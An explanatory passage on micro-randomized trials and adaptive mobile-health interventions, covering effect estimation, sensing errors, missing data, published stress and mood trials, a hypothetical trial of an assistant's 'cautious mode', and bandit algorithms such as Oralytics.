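*A* is 1 if the system acted and 0 if it didn't, and *p* is the probability that it would act. Centering means subtracting *p* from *A*. In HeartSteps, where *p* was 0.6, a moment with a suggestion counts as 0.4 and a moment without one as −0.6. These values average out to zero whatever happened earlier, so mistakes in the rough prediction don't distort the estimated effect, as long as the formula for the effect itself is right. This is useful because nobody can correctly model everything that might influence a person's next half hour. A better prediction makes the estimate more precise.

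The weights matter when the probability of acting varies. If a system acts in 60 percent of stressed moments and 20 percent of calm ones, the moments when it acted include too many stressed ones for a fair overall comparison. Analysts can choose a common reference probability, say 40 percent, for both the weights and the centering. They weight each moment when the system acted by 0.4 divided by the actual probability of acting, which gives 0.67 for stressed moments and 2 for calm ones. They weight each moment when it didn't act by 0.6 divided by the actual probability of not acting, which gives 1.5 for stressed moments and 0.75 for calm ones.

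### A trial for an assistant

Developers could test the assistant from the resignation example in the same way. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) has already applied the method to an AI tool.

The decision point could be the user's first message of the day. The software would then assign the rest of that day, with equal probability, to the assistant's ordinary behavior or to a cautious mode, in which the assistant would give shorter replies and offer to postpone any request that is hard to undo until the next day. The user could always decline the offer. A day would not count as available if the first message concerned an emergency or the user had paused the trial. A missing sleep record shouldn't make a day unavailable, since the finished product will also have to work after nights when the ring was charging.

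The language model should not see the sleep record in either mode. If it did, it might respond more gently after short nights without being instructed to, and users would then receive some of the treatment on days meant for ordinary behavior. The software should store the record separately for the analysis.

The main outcome should be one that users would accept as a measure of help. Each evening, they could rate from 1 to 7 how far the assistant had helped them do what they wanted that day. A week after each decision that was hard to undo, the assistant could also ask whether they had acted at the right time, which would capture regret about waiting too long as well as acting too soon. The number of postponed emails would be a bad measure, because the cautious mode would score well on it even if every delay did harm. Time spent in the app would be just as bad, because shorter replies take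 less time to read whether or not they help.

The analysis should include every available day, not only days when someone asked for something irreversible. Short replies might lead some users to give up before dictating a letter, so the days with such requests would not be comparable between the two modes. However, few days include a resignation, so a daily trial would provide little evidence about the offer to postpone. Developers who care mainly about the offer could randomize it at the moment of the request. Qian and colleagues suggest something similar for people who ask an app for help with a cigarette craving, with the request as the decision point.

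The cautious mode also combines two changes, so if it helped, developers would not know which one was responsible. They could randomize the length of replies and the offer independently. Users will still notice the difference, and their ratings may partly reflect what they think of being handled with care. Comparing versions that are equally noticeable can reduce this problem. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, does this by testing two kinds of persuasive reminder against a neutral one.

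The moderator would be last night's sleep, measured as hours below the person's own average. The ring records this before the first message. For simplicity, the table below groups nights as either short or ordinary.

| Effect of cautious mode after ordinary nights | Effect after short nights | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps about as much | Using it every day, without sleep data |
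| No effect, or harm | Helps | Using it only after short nights |
| Helps | No effect, or harm | Using it except after short nights |
| No effect | No effect | Dropping it |

The result in the third row is a real possibility, because tired people may be the least willing to put up with an offer to wait. The result in the first row would also be good for users, even though it would mean the ring wasn't needed.

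Before starting a trial, developers need to know how often short nights occur and how often users accept the offer. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a similar preliminary step for a version of the chatbot app Wysa for people with chronic pain. In a four-week trial with and without adaptive support, researchers will count how often each decision rule applies and how often people respond. They will use the counts and interviews to design a 12-week MRT.

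### How sensing errors shrink the result

Suppose the cautious mode improves the evening rating by 0.40 standard deviations on days when users are exhausted and has no effect on other days. Analysts can see only whom the system flags, not who is exhausted, so the flagged group includes many rested people and the unflagged group includes some exhausted ones.

The dilution depends on two quantities. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of non-flags that are right. Let *d*₁ be the effect on exhausted people and *d*₀ the effect on everyone else. If the effect depends only on a person's true state, then:

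> Effect when flagged = PPV × *d*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *d*₀
>
> Effect when not flagged = (1 − NPV) × *d*₁ + NPV × *d*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

> Observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

The detector from the previous section has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, and the state is present 10 percent of the time. Of its 26 flags per 100 moments, 8 are right, so PPV is 0.31. Of its 74 non-flags, 72 are right, so NPV is 0.97. The factor, PPV + NPV − 1, is therefore 0.28, and the true difference of 0.40 appears as 0.11.

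Detecting the smaller difference takes a much larger trial. The number of decision points needed rises with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks, which on its own would mean nearly 13 times as many. This is partly offset because the detector flags 26 percent of moments instead of 10 percent, and a comparison is more precise when the groups are closer in size. Overall, the trial needs about six times as many decision points as it would with a perfect detector. With the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and no missing data, the assistant trial would need about 13,000 days instead of about 2,200. If each person took part for 60 days, that would be about 216 people instead of 37.

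Better specificity also helps a great deal. If specificity is 95 percent and sensitivity stays the same, the difference appears as 0.25, and the trial needs only about twice as many decision points as it would with a perfect detector. Epidemiologists face the same problem with workplace exposures that they can't measure well. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* notes that such errors tend to lower a study's power but, in simple cases, are not expected to make false positives more common. A weak or absent sleep effect in an assistant trial could therefore mean either that sleep doesn't matter or that the ring is too inaccurate to show that it does.

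For a company deciding whether to release the feature with *this* ring, though, the diluted figure is the relevant one, because its customers will experience the same errors. Those errors may even make a helpful action harmful on average. If the cautious mode improved the rating by 0.40 for the 8 in 26 flagged people who were exhausted, but irritated the other 18 and lowered their rating by 0.20, its average effect on flagged days would be about −0.02.

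The formula fails if the detector's mistakes are related to the effect. If a pause would most help people who lie awake with worry, the ring would often record those people as asleep, and the observed difference would shrink by more than the formula predicts.

### Effects that fade or spill over

HeartSteps lost most of its effect within three weeks. If the decline had continued in a straight line, the effect would have reached zero after about 28 days. People may have stopped responding to the suggestions because they saw them often, which is called *habituation*, or the suggestions may have become repetitive. A two-week trial would have missed most of the decline and made the app look far better than it was. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes the follow-up study, which ran the randomization for a year.

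The people available for the trial may also change. Klasnja and colleagues note that participants who find the suggestions annoying may keep switching them off, and the analysis then excludes those moments. A stable effect in the final weeks might reflect only the people who still liked the app.

Actions can also have delayed effects. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores a lunchtime suggestion to walk to a salad bar but remembers it and goes the next day. If the app sends nothing that day, the walk counts toward the comparison group and makes suggestions look less useful than they are. A user whose assistant suggested sleeping on a decision on Monday might likewise do so unprompted on Tuesday. Boruvka and colleagues' method can estimate delayed effects from outcomes at later decision points, though these effects are often harder to detect because so much else happens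 in between.

An assistant with memory has a source of carry-over that a walking app doesn't. If Monday's short replies are still in the model's context on Tuesday, it may keep giving short replies when it is supposed to behave normally. Developers would need to keep the trial's instructions and previous replies out of the next day's context, then check that the two modes differ.

### Missing data

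Zhang and colleagues examined missing data in MARS, a ten-day MRT of prompts for people trying to quit smoking. An hour after each randomization, participants received a question on their phones about whether they had used any strategy to manage their urges or feelings. They did not answer for 1,337 of the 3,860 randomized decision points (35 percent). Response rates were consistently low in the last two hours of each study day, and people with a history of heavier tobacco use tended to answer more often.

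Most analysts leave out decision points without an outcome, which reduces precision and can bias the result. Zhang and colleagues explain that if stressed people are less likely both to follow a suggestion and to answer the survey, the remaining data will contain too many successes. Researchers can check whether missing answers are related to the time of day or a participant's background, but not whether people failed to answer because the prompt hadn't helped. If the assistant trial lost 35 percent of its evening ratings, it would need about 330 people instead of 216 to regain its precision, and the extra people wouldn't remove the bias.

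Sensor data go missing too. In MARS, 42 percent of all possible decision points lacked information on whether the participant was driving or had turned on privacy mode. The researchers randomized at those moments anyway, which roughly doubled the number of randomized decision points but may have sent some prompts to people who couldn't respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that gaps in a trial are likely to recur in the finished product, so designers should use the trial to decide what the system will do when data are missing. For the assistant, they could compare the effect of the cautious mode on mornings with and without a sleep record.

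### From the next hour to the next six months

Acting on a state may help that evening without helping over six months. Qian and colleagues give the example of someone who walks after a suggestion and then walks less later in the day. An assistant might likewise stop users from sending a few rash emails but make them worse at judging for themselves when to wait. An MRT is poorly suited to detecting this because every participant receives a mixture of both treatments, so none goes six months without the cautious mode. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) offers a way to model how repeated treatments in an MRT affect a long-term outcome, but one cautious morning out of 180 is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on how someone feels at the end.

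Researchers therefore use the MRT to improve an intervention before they test it. Once they settle on a decision rule, they compare the finished system with a control in a standard trial. A confirmatory trial of the assistant could assign each person to one of three versions for six months: ordinary behavior, the cautious mode every day, or the cautious mode only after short nights. Comparing the last two groups would show whether using the sleep data adds any benefit. BariFit did something similar within a single study. It randomized activity suggestions at each decision point but assigned each participant at the start to one of two complete rules for setting daily step goals.

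### Trials with a single person

All these designs estimate averages, which can hide people who respond in opposite ways. An *N-of-1 trial* tests what works for one person, usually by alternating treatments in a random order over several periods. Dempsey and colleagues note that researchers usually assume that one treatment's effects don't carry over into the next period, and often that the effect stays constant. The second assumption would be risky for prompts, given how quickly HeartSteps suggestions lost their effect.

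*Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* (2026) tested whether learning one's own results reduces stress. It enrolled 212 adults with elevated stress and assigned half to N-of-1 trials, in which they alternated between mindfulness meditation, yoga and brisk walking in two-week blocks for 12 weeks. The others used the same three activities as they liked. Everyone rated their stress from 0 to 10 three times a day. People in the N-of-1 group then received a report on which activity had worked best for them, and all participants chose one activity to continue.

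Average stress fell by 0.50 points in the N-of-1 group and 0.31 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.496). Anyone looking only at the N-of-1 group's scores before and after would have credited the personal reports with the whole fall. Only 41 of the 81 people who received a recommendation and made a choice followed it, and about half of all participants chose walking. Stress fell more among those who followed their recommendation than in the comparison group (p = 0.049). But the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and the people who chose to follow the advice may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their stress.

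An assistant could run an N-of-1 trial for anyone willing to answer a question every evening. A 60-day trial would include about 30 days in each mode, which might be enough to show whether one suits the user much better. It would not be enough to tailor the mode to their sleep, because if one night in ten is short, the trial would include only six short nights, or about three in each mode.

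## Do messages timed by mood, sleep or stress work better?

Messages can help more after a bad week than after a good one, but the gains in trials have been small. The best evidence comes from medical interns who reported their own mood and wore a wristband that recorded their sleep. Attempts to respond to stress as it happens have been less successful. In the most direct comparison, people's stress fell by about the same amount whether a short exercise was timed by a sensor or at random. Some systems rarely detected the state they were built to detect.

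The case for timed support rests on three claims, and each needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Support helps | Support against no support, with chance deciding who gets it or when |
| The person's state changes the effect | The same comparison, made separately in bad states and in better ones |
| A sensor can find the right moments | Support at moments the sensor picks against the same support at other moments |

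Trials give modest support to the first claim, and one large trial supports the second. So far, almost no evidence supports the third as a way to make people feel less stressed.

### A trial with 1,565 medical interns

Medical interns, who are in their first year of training after medical school, have several times the general population's rate of depression. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a micro-randomized trial with 1,565 interns. The trial, part of the Intern Health Study, began as they started work in the summer of 2018 and ran for 26 weeks. Each intern wore a Fitbit and answered one question about their mood every evening.

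Every week, software randomly assigned each intern to receive messages about one topic (mood, activity or sleep) or no messages. During a message week, interns had a 50 percent chance each day of getting a message at 3 p.m. Some messages were tips, such as "Treat yourself to your favorite meal." Others reported the intern's own data, for instance by comparing their average sleep with the 6 hours 42 minutes typical for interns. The researchers randomized whole weeks because they wanted to change behavior over several days and doubted that one message would do much for someone so busy.

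They then compared weeks with and without messages and tested whether the difference depended on how the previous week had gone:

| Messages | Previous week | Effect on the current week | Cutoff the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | Average mood of 3 | Mood +0.19 points | Send if mood was below 7 |
| Any kind | Average mood of 9 | Mood −0.12 points | |
| Sleep | 5 hours a night | Sleep +8 minutes a night | Send if sleep was below 6.9 hours |
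| Sleep | 8 hours a night | Sleep −5 minutes a night | |
| Activity | 5,625 steps a day | +165 steps a day | Send if steps were below 10,614 |
| Activity | 12,100 steps a day | −60 steps a day | |

Ordinary recovery can't explain the gains after bad weeks, because the interns who by chance got no messages had the same opportunity to recover.

The messages' effect on mood fell by 0.052 points for each extra point of mood in the previous week (95 percent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.081). This pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak, and the examples in the table make it look stronger than it was for most interns. Weekly mood averaged 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a week at 3 was almost three standard deviations below the mean. Half of all weekly averages were between 6.5 and 8, and in that range the effect estimated from the fitted line was between about +0.01 and −0.07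 points.

The estimated effect of a message is zero when the previous week's mood is about 6.7. In a rough calculation assuming that weekly moods are roughly normally distributed, sending messages only after weeks below that point would raise average mood by about 0.02 points compared with never sending any. Sending them every week would lower it by about 0.03. Timing would therefore help more by withholding messages after higher-mood weeks than by sending them after lower-mood ones.

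The suggested cutoff for steps would barely limit when messages are sent. Three-quarters of the weekly averages were below 10,050 steps, so a designer who followed the rule would send activity messages after most weeks.

### How firm the intern results are

The losses after good weeks are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers fitted a straight line, and a line that starts above zero and slopes downward must eventually cross it. When they allowed the line to bend, the effect of messages after weeks of long sleep or many steps was close to zero instead of negative. The five minutes of lost sleep may come from fitting a straight line. The harm to mood is harder to dismiss, because messages slightly lowered mood on average across the trial, so they must have lowered it in at least some weeks.

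The trial did not test why cheerful interns might feel worse after a message, but one possible reason is the content. A sample message told interns that the average intern's mood drops by 7.5 percent once the year begins, which could discourage someone who is feeling good.

Interns skipped surveys and took off their Fitbits, so the researchers filled the gaps with estimated values, repeated this 20 times and combined the results. The findings for mood and sleep held up when they changed the estimation method, but the finding for steps depended on which method they used.

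The comparison also doesn't separate interns having a bad week from interns whose mood is usually low. An intern whose mood averaged 5 last week could be either, because the researchers used the weekly mood itself, not its distance from the intern's own average. Messages might therefore help unhappy people more without helping anyone more in their worse weeks. If so, an app could ask about mood once and would have no reason to keep tracking it. However, fixed characteristics such as gender and a history of depression did little to predict how well messages worked, which counts against this reading.

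Matching the subject of the message to the problem didn't seem to matter much for mood. After a week when mood was at 3, sleep messages raised it by an estimated 0.23 points, mood messages by 0.19 and activity messages by 0.16. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory and calculated no P values for it, but interns in a bad week may have responded to being contacted, whatever the message was about.

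Messages about sleep and activity slightly increased sleep and steps on average, and the researchers found no strong evidence that these effects changed over the six months. In HeartSteps, by contrast, suggestions lost most of their effect within three weeks. But the trial found no effect on long-term mental health, including scores on a standard depression questionnaire. A gain of 0.19 points in a bad week may be too small or too rare to alter the course of depression.

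These results are based on seven-day averages, so they support paying attention to a run of short nights or low moods but can't show whether an assistant should behave differently after one four-hour night. NeCamp and colleagues see their cutoffs as proposals that need confirmatory trials before anyone uses them widely. They cite two earlier studies that used a rule fixed in advance to send messages when people reported an unusual mood or high stress, and say that both found an advantage for such timing. In those studies, as in the mood results for the interns, people told the system how they felt.

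### Letting the heart choose the moment

A sensor could spare people those questions. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested this in two trials with 60 and 50 healthy people, mostly students in their early twenties. Participants wore a chest monitor that recorded the heart's electrical signal, which avoids the weaknesses of wrist pulse measurements.

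On the first day, the monitor measured how each person's heart rate variability (HRV) changed with movement. On the three days of the trial, software compared each minute's HRV with the value predicted for that amount of movement. It sent a prompt when HRV had been at least half a standard deviation below the predicted value in 13 of the last 28 minutes. Climbing stairs should not trigger a prompt, because the prediction already accounts for the drop in HRV during exertion. Other prompts came at random times.

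Each prompt asked for a one-minute exercise. In the first trial, participants breathed slowly, at six breaths a minute. In the second, they were randomly assigned to focus on their breathing or on a nearby inanimate object. They rated their stress from 1 to 5 immediately before and after each exercise.

Stress fell by an average of 0.12 points in the first trial and 0.07 in the second. Neither trial found a significant difference between triggered and random prompts. Rumination, meaning repetitive negative thoughts, also fell after both kinds of prompt, again with no significant difference between them. Looking at an object lowered stress about as much as mindful breathing did.

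The first trial found no significant difference between triggered and random prompts, but it could have missed a real one. The reported difference was 0.02 points, and its P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points. That margin is larger than the whole average fall, so triggered exercises could have worked twice as well as random ones, or not at all. The second trial had far more triggered prompts and also found no advantage, which makes a large advantage less likely.

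These trials also can't show how much the exercises reduced stress. Every prompt came with an exercise, so there were no comparable moments when someone rated their stress, did nothing for a minute and rated it again. People who have just been told to relax may also report feeling calmer because they think they should.

The results for HRV itself were more favorable. In the ten minutes after the exercise, it rose more after triggered prompts than after random ones, by roughly 13 percentage points in the first trial and 10 in the second. Some of this difference must be a rebound, because low HRV triggered the prompts and unusually low values tend to rise on their own. HRV was about 30 percent lower before triggered prompts.

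To check for a rebound, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues searched the recordings for episodes that met the trigger rule but led to no prompt. HRV recovered less after these than after prompted episodes. This is good evidence that the exercises had an effect, though weaker than randomization would have provided. Some episodes led to no prompt because the system sends none for an hour after each trigger, so those people may have just finished an exercise. A trial could remove this doubt by randomly withholding prompts for half of the triggers.

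Whether this counts as success depends on which proximal outcome the designers chose. Low HRV looks like a good time to send a message if the goal is to help HRV recover. But the two trials give no reason to expect that timing messages with a chest monitor, rather than at random, will make people feel less stressed. The researchers suggest that steadier HRV may benefit the heart, but an increase in HRV over ten minutes doesn't establish that.

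### Detectors that rarely fire

The heart trials had a more basic problem, because the same rule triggered prompts for very different shares of two similar groups of young people. In the first trial, 40 of the 60 participants never triggered a prompt in three days, so the comparison of triggered and random moments rests on the other 20. In the second, only 6 of 50 never did. A designer who had seen only one of the trials would have misjudged how often the system would send prompts.

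A trial with people trying to quit smoking went less well. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) gave 38 people a chest strap and two wrist sensors for two weeks. Algorithms were supposed to detect smoking and *negative affect*, which covers feelings such as anxiety, guilt and irritability. At selected moments, the phone would randomly send or withhold a short mindfulness exercise or a motivational message. The researchers wanted to intervene at both calm and distressed moments, because bad moods often lead to relapse.

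The system almost never detected distress. Participants completed only six surveys after it detected high negative affect and five after it detected smoking, together less than 2 percent of all surveys. Despite extensive testing beforehand, the algorithm for negative affect was too strict, and the software had the wrong settings for the orientation of the wrist sensors.

So the researchers dropped those moments and analyzed the ones the system had classed as calm or smoke-free. They acknowledge that some of these may have been neither. The trial could no longer test the timing, because it could not compare support in distress with support in calm.

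The study could still test whether the messages helped at all. The main analysis covered the 16 participants who wore the sensors on at least 8 of the 14 days and completed at least 60 percent of the exercises. In the final week, their negative affect averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a message and 2.07 when the phone had sent none. The messages had no significant effect in the four days before participants quit or over the ten days afterward as a whole.

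Vinci and colleagues suggest that people needed a week of practice before the exercises worked. Chance is another good explanation, because the researchers ran 27 tests (nine outcomes in each of three periods) and only this one was significant. They used a stricter threshold than usual, 0.014, but 27 independent tests at that threshold would still produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. The tests here overlapped, so the exact figure would differ, but the result still calls for caution.

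*Sense2Stop*, a trial with 75 smokers in Chicago, used the same family of sensors and stress algorithm. It randomized prompts for a stress-management exercise separately in stressed and calm minutes, as Dempsey and colleagues had proposed. In the protocol (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), the main outcome was whether the person was stressed in the next two hours.

According to the protocol, stress makes a relapse more likely, which is a reason to act, but it may also take up the attention a person needs to use help. The researchers predicted that prompts would work better under stress, but designed the trial so that it could show the opposite.

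A design like that needs continuous sensor data, and many participants didn't supply enough. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*, a secondary analysis of the three days before people quit smoking, could use data from only 45 of the 75 participants.

### Detectors that always find something

Defining stress relative to each person can keep a system from going silent. *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions based on real-time detection of daily-life stress* (Bögemann, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes how the DynaM-INT study did this with students aged 18 to 27 who had raised levels of psychological symptoms. Ten times a day, the students received questions about their mood on a phone, and a wristband supplied their heart rate and skin conductance for the previous ten minutes. Software combined the answers and wristband data into one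 stress score and prompted an exercise when the score was above a personal threshold. It first set each threshold so that 40 percent of the student's answers from a trial week would have counted as stressful.

This system triggered an average of 1.6 exercises a day, after 43 percent of the surveys. The researchers designed it to trigger often because they wanted students to practice regularly, even in weeks without severe stress. But "high stress" may then mean only that a moment was worse than usual for that person. Someone having an easy month would still get prompts meant for their most stressful moments.

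The threshold also depends on which week the software learns from. The researchers told students to choose an ordinary week, without exams or major deadlines. Readings from a later exam period would be high by comparison, and a system that couldn't adjust its threshold would prompt students constantly. DynaM-INT included a way to adjust it.

Its other difficulty was the effort it required. The study enrolled 215 students and analyzed 176. They answered 43 percent of the surveys and followed 43 percent of the prompts to exercise. The software needed a survey answer to calculate the score, so it could not check for stress at most of the scheduled moments. Those may have included some of the most stressful ones, since a student in a crisis is unlikely to stop and rate seven feelings. About a third of the completed surveys also lacked usable wristband data.

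The paper shows that the system can run in students' ordinary lives at five sites in four countries. A later paper is meant to report whether the exercises helped. Good results would not show what the wristband added unless the researchers compared prompts based on wristband data and mood reports with prompts based on mood reports alone.

### Stress prompts at work

*Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-week study of 86 workers who received short exercises for stress. Some chose the times in advance, while others were prompted by a system when it estimated their stress was high.

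People with system-timed prompts completed significantly more exercises, but they did not have significantly less stress, either right after an exercise or over the whole study. The extra exercises are an achievement, since many wellness programs fail because too few people use them. But if the system had also found the moments when help mattered most, the advantage in stress should have been easier to see.

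The study compared prompts timed by estimated stress with prompts sent at times users had picked. User-picked times are a demanding standard because people know when their meetings are. A group with randomly timed prompts would have shown whether the stress estimate added any benefit beyond the reminder.

Suh, Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction*, later examined 1,585 prompts sent to the 43 people in the system-timed group. Their account of the stress score helps explain the result. The score averaged five numbers: emails received, meetings that day, how much of the day had passed, frowning minus smiling as seen by a webcam, and heart rate. The system compared this score and the workers' own ratings with the averages from the first week. Three of the five numbers describe only the workday, so a person who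 enjoys a busy afternoon would score as more stressed at four o'clock than at ten in the morning.

Having more meetings raised a person's stress score, which made the system more likely to send a prompt. But people with more meetings were less likely to start an exercise when prompted (odds ratio 0.62). The system therefore tended to prompt people on days when they were less able to respond.

Workers could postpone a prompt until later that day, and they were more likely to take up a postponed prompt than other prompts (odds ratio 1.77). This doesn't prove that postponing helps, because someone who bothers to reschedule an exercise is probably more willing to do it. The result does fit with what participants told Howe and colleagues. They felt the prompts kept them accountable but wanted some say over the timing.

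Kunas (2026) tested a more recent workplace app, RELAX, with 46 employees for six weeks and found mixed results (*Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*). An armband measured heart rate variability (HRV). The app offered help from a pool of 179 short exercises and lessons when two HRV measures passed personal limits in two successive five-minute windows, or when an employee reported a low mood.

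Daily ratings of chronic stress fell slightly over the six weeks, from 3.13 to 2.92, and people described their most recent stressful event as less intense. Their momentary arousal and work-related distress did not change. One HRV measure moved in the direction supposed to indicate more stress, though researchers dispute whether it indicates stress at all. The study had no group without the app, so the improvements could have come from a quieter period at work.

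RELAX, like the smoking trials, had gaps in its data. The sensors supplied only 45 to 60 percent of the possible readings, depending on the phase and the measure, partly because the armband kept losing its connection to the app in the early weeks. Participants found the app easier to use as the study went on, after the developers fixed some of the faults, but they tended to become less satisfied with it.

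### Choosing the exercise instead of the moment

A person's state could also determine *which* help they get. The evidence for this is thin, but some of it is encouraging. *Addressing mental health with daily life ecological momentary interventions* compared short exercises based on gratitude, savoring, acceptance and cognitive reappraisal (looking at a situation in a different light). Negative feelings fell after the gratitude and savoring exercises. Acceptance exercises lowered negative feelings specifically when they were high to begin with, and reappraisal did not improve mood.

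High ratings tend to fall on their own, which could explain part of the result for acceptance. But ratings should also have fallen on their own for people who did the reappraisal exercises. If the pattern holds up, a system might offer a gratitude exercise to almost anyone and save acceptance exercises for bad moments.

*Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) reports that stress fell by an average of 0.64 points on a seven-point scale when software chose exercises to suit the person and the context, compared with 0.39 points when exercises were chosen at random. The difference of a quarter of a point is modest, but a comparison with random exercises is more useful than a before-and-after score alone. The result concerns the choice of exercise, so it doesn't show whether the software could also choose a better time for it.

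RELAX tested something similar and found no difference. For the last three weeks of the study, Kunas randomly assigned employees to a version that learned from their own ratings of the exercises or one that learned from everybody's. The test was weak because people received an average of only ten exercises over the entire study, which gave the software little to learn from, and they still had to answer a series of questions each time to narrow down the choice.

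An app that follows simple rules doesn't need to learn, but someone has to choose the cutoffs. In *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) asked eight Japanese adults to rate their stress from 0 to 100 three times a day. The app recommended a breathing exercise for scores of 40 to 59, a mindfulness exercise for 60 to 79, a muscle relaxation exercise for 80 or more, and nothing below 40. The researchers describe these rules as somewhat arbitrary, and the trial could not test them because it did not randomly assign different exercises to people with the same stress level.

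Average stress fell from 48 to 42 points right after an exercise, but it might have fallen anyway. Each person began the exercises on a randomly chosen day, after 7 to 14 days, and reported stress was lower after they began than before (P = 0.005). This is better evidence because the random start makes it less likely that the whole group happened to have a calmer few weeks. Still, a study of eight people can't show how well this would work for others.

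### What the trials show when combined

*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) combined trials of phone-based support published between 2018 and May 2025. In the 22 trials with a usable control group, the support improved mental health by 0.15 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). The average person who received it therefore did better than about 56 percent of the people who did not, compared with 50 percent if it had no effect.

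The benefit was 0.21 standard deviations for symptoms of depression and anxiety and 0.03, close to zero, for positive well-being, although the trials could not establish that the two effects differed. The reviewers rated the certainty of the overall result as low. They judged only one of the 23 studies to have a low risk of bias. In the others, the risk often arose because participants had not used the app as intended or had dropped out.

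Despite the title, most of these interventions were not just-in-time adaptive interventions. The reviewers classed only 8 of the 23 as adapting to the person's momentary state. The others were simpler, and some sent support at fixed times. The result of 0.15 is therefore evidence that short exercises and messages on a phone help a little, but it can't be credited to adaptation. An app that sent the same exercises every day at noon might work as well.

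The review also reports much larger, lasting benefits of 0.92 standard deviations one month after the support ended and 0.45 after three to six months. These figures compare people who had the app with themselves at the start, not with a control group, and many people join a mental health trial during a bad period and would have improved without any help. The reviewers also suggest that programs shorter than six weeks have more durable effects. Those programs had a larger follow-up effect (0.71 against 0.52), but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and these figures also lack a control group.

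Truly adaptive systems for mental health are still rare in this literature. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, a review based on a search in August 2023, found only nine papers that described their system as a just-in-time adaptive intervention. They covered five systems: two for bulimia and one each for depression, insomnia and stress during pregnancy. The smallest study had five participants.

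Larger trials are under way or awaiting analysis, but size alone won't show whether timing matters. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* (Johnson, Zawadzki and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that enrolled 213 middle-aged adults and had not begun its analysis in January 2025. Participants answer eight surveys a day. One group gets a very brief exercise whenever a participant's stress response is unusually strong for that person. The control group answers the same surveys and can read the same general advice about stress but gets no exercises, so any difference between the groups could come from the exercises themselves rather than their timing.

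This is a better control than most because it allows for the possibility that answering surveys about stress changes how people feel. It will show whether the exercises and their timing together help, and whether people then sleep better and move more. The researchers would need a third group that received the same number of exercises at random moments to test whether the timing itself helps.

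## What should the system optimize, and when should it stay silent?

A system that learns from its users gets better at raising whatever its designers measure. If that measure poorly reflects whether people are helped, more learning can make the system worse. The measure also determines when the system should stay silent, because a prompt is worth sending only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Some of that harm comes later, when people who get too many prompts stop reading them.

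### How a system learns its rule

NeCamp and colleagues based their suggested cutoffs for medical interns on an analysis done after the trial. A *contextual bandit* instead adjusts its rule while people use the system. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines wants to play the one that has paid best so far, but has to try the others sometimes in case one is better. "Contextual" means the best choice can depend on the situation.

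Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, is a useful example because its developers have published most of its design. A sensor in a toothbrush can also measure brushing far more directly than any watch measures stress. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a trial with 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics. For 70 days, the algorithm decided each morning and evening whether to send a patient an encouraging prompt:

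1. It observes the person's *state*: the time of day, how well they brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before.
2. It predicts how much a prompt would raise the *reward*, a number based on the next brushing, and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. It sends a prompt with a probability that rises with the estimated chance that the prompt would help.
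4. The toothbrush records what happens, and every Sunday the algorithm updates its predictions.

Suppose the algorithm predicts that a prompt would add 5 seconds of good brushing, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are normally distributed, the prompt has a 69 percent chance of helping. Under the standard method, *Thompson sampling*, the algorithm would send it 69 percent of the time. Oralytics uses a smoothed version. The randomness keeps the algorithm from abandoning an option after a few unlucky results, and it lets researchers estimate the effect of prompts afterward. But the algorithm also sometimes sends a prompt that it predicts will be useless. That is acceptable for a toothbrushing reminder, but it would be hard to justify an assistant that held back some resignation letters at random to measure the effect.

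All participants shared one model because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn much about each individual. When Trella and colleagues reran the trial in simulation, the shared model produced an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for a separate model per person. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that separate models had no advantage with ten weeks of data.

### Charging for too many prompts

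The reward in Oralytics has two parts:

> Reward = brushing quality − cost of prompting

Brushing quality is the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. It is capped at 180 seconds, so the algorithm can't raise it further by getting people to brush longer.

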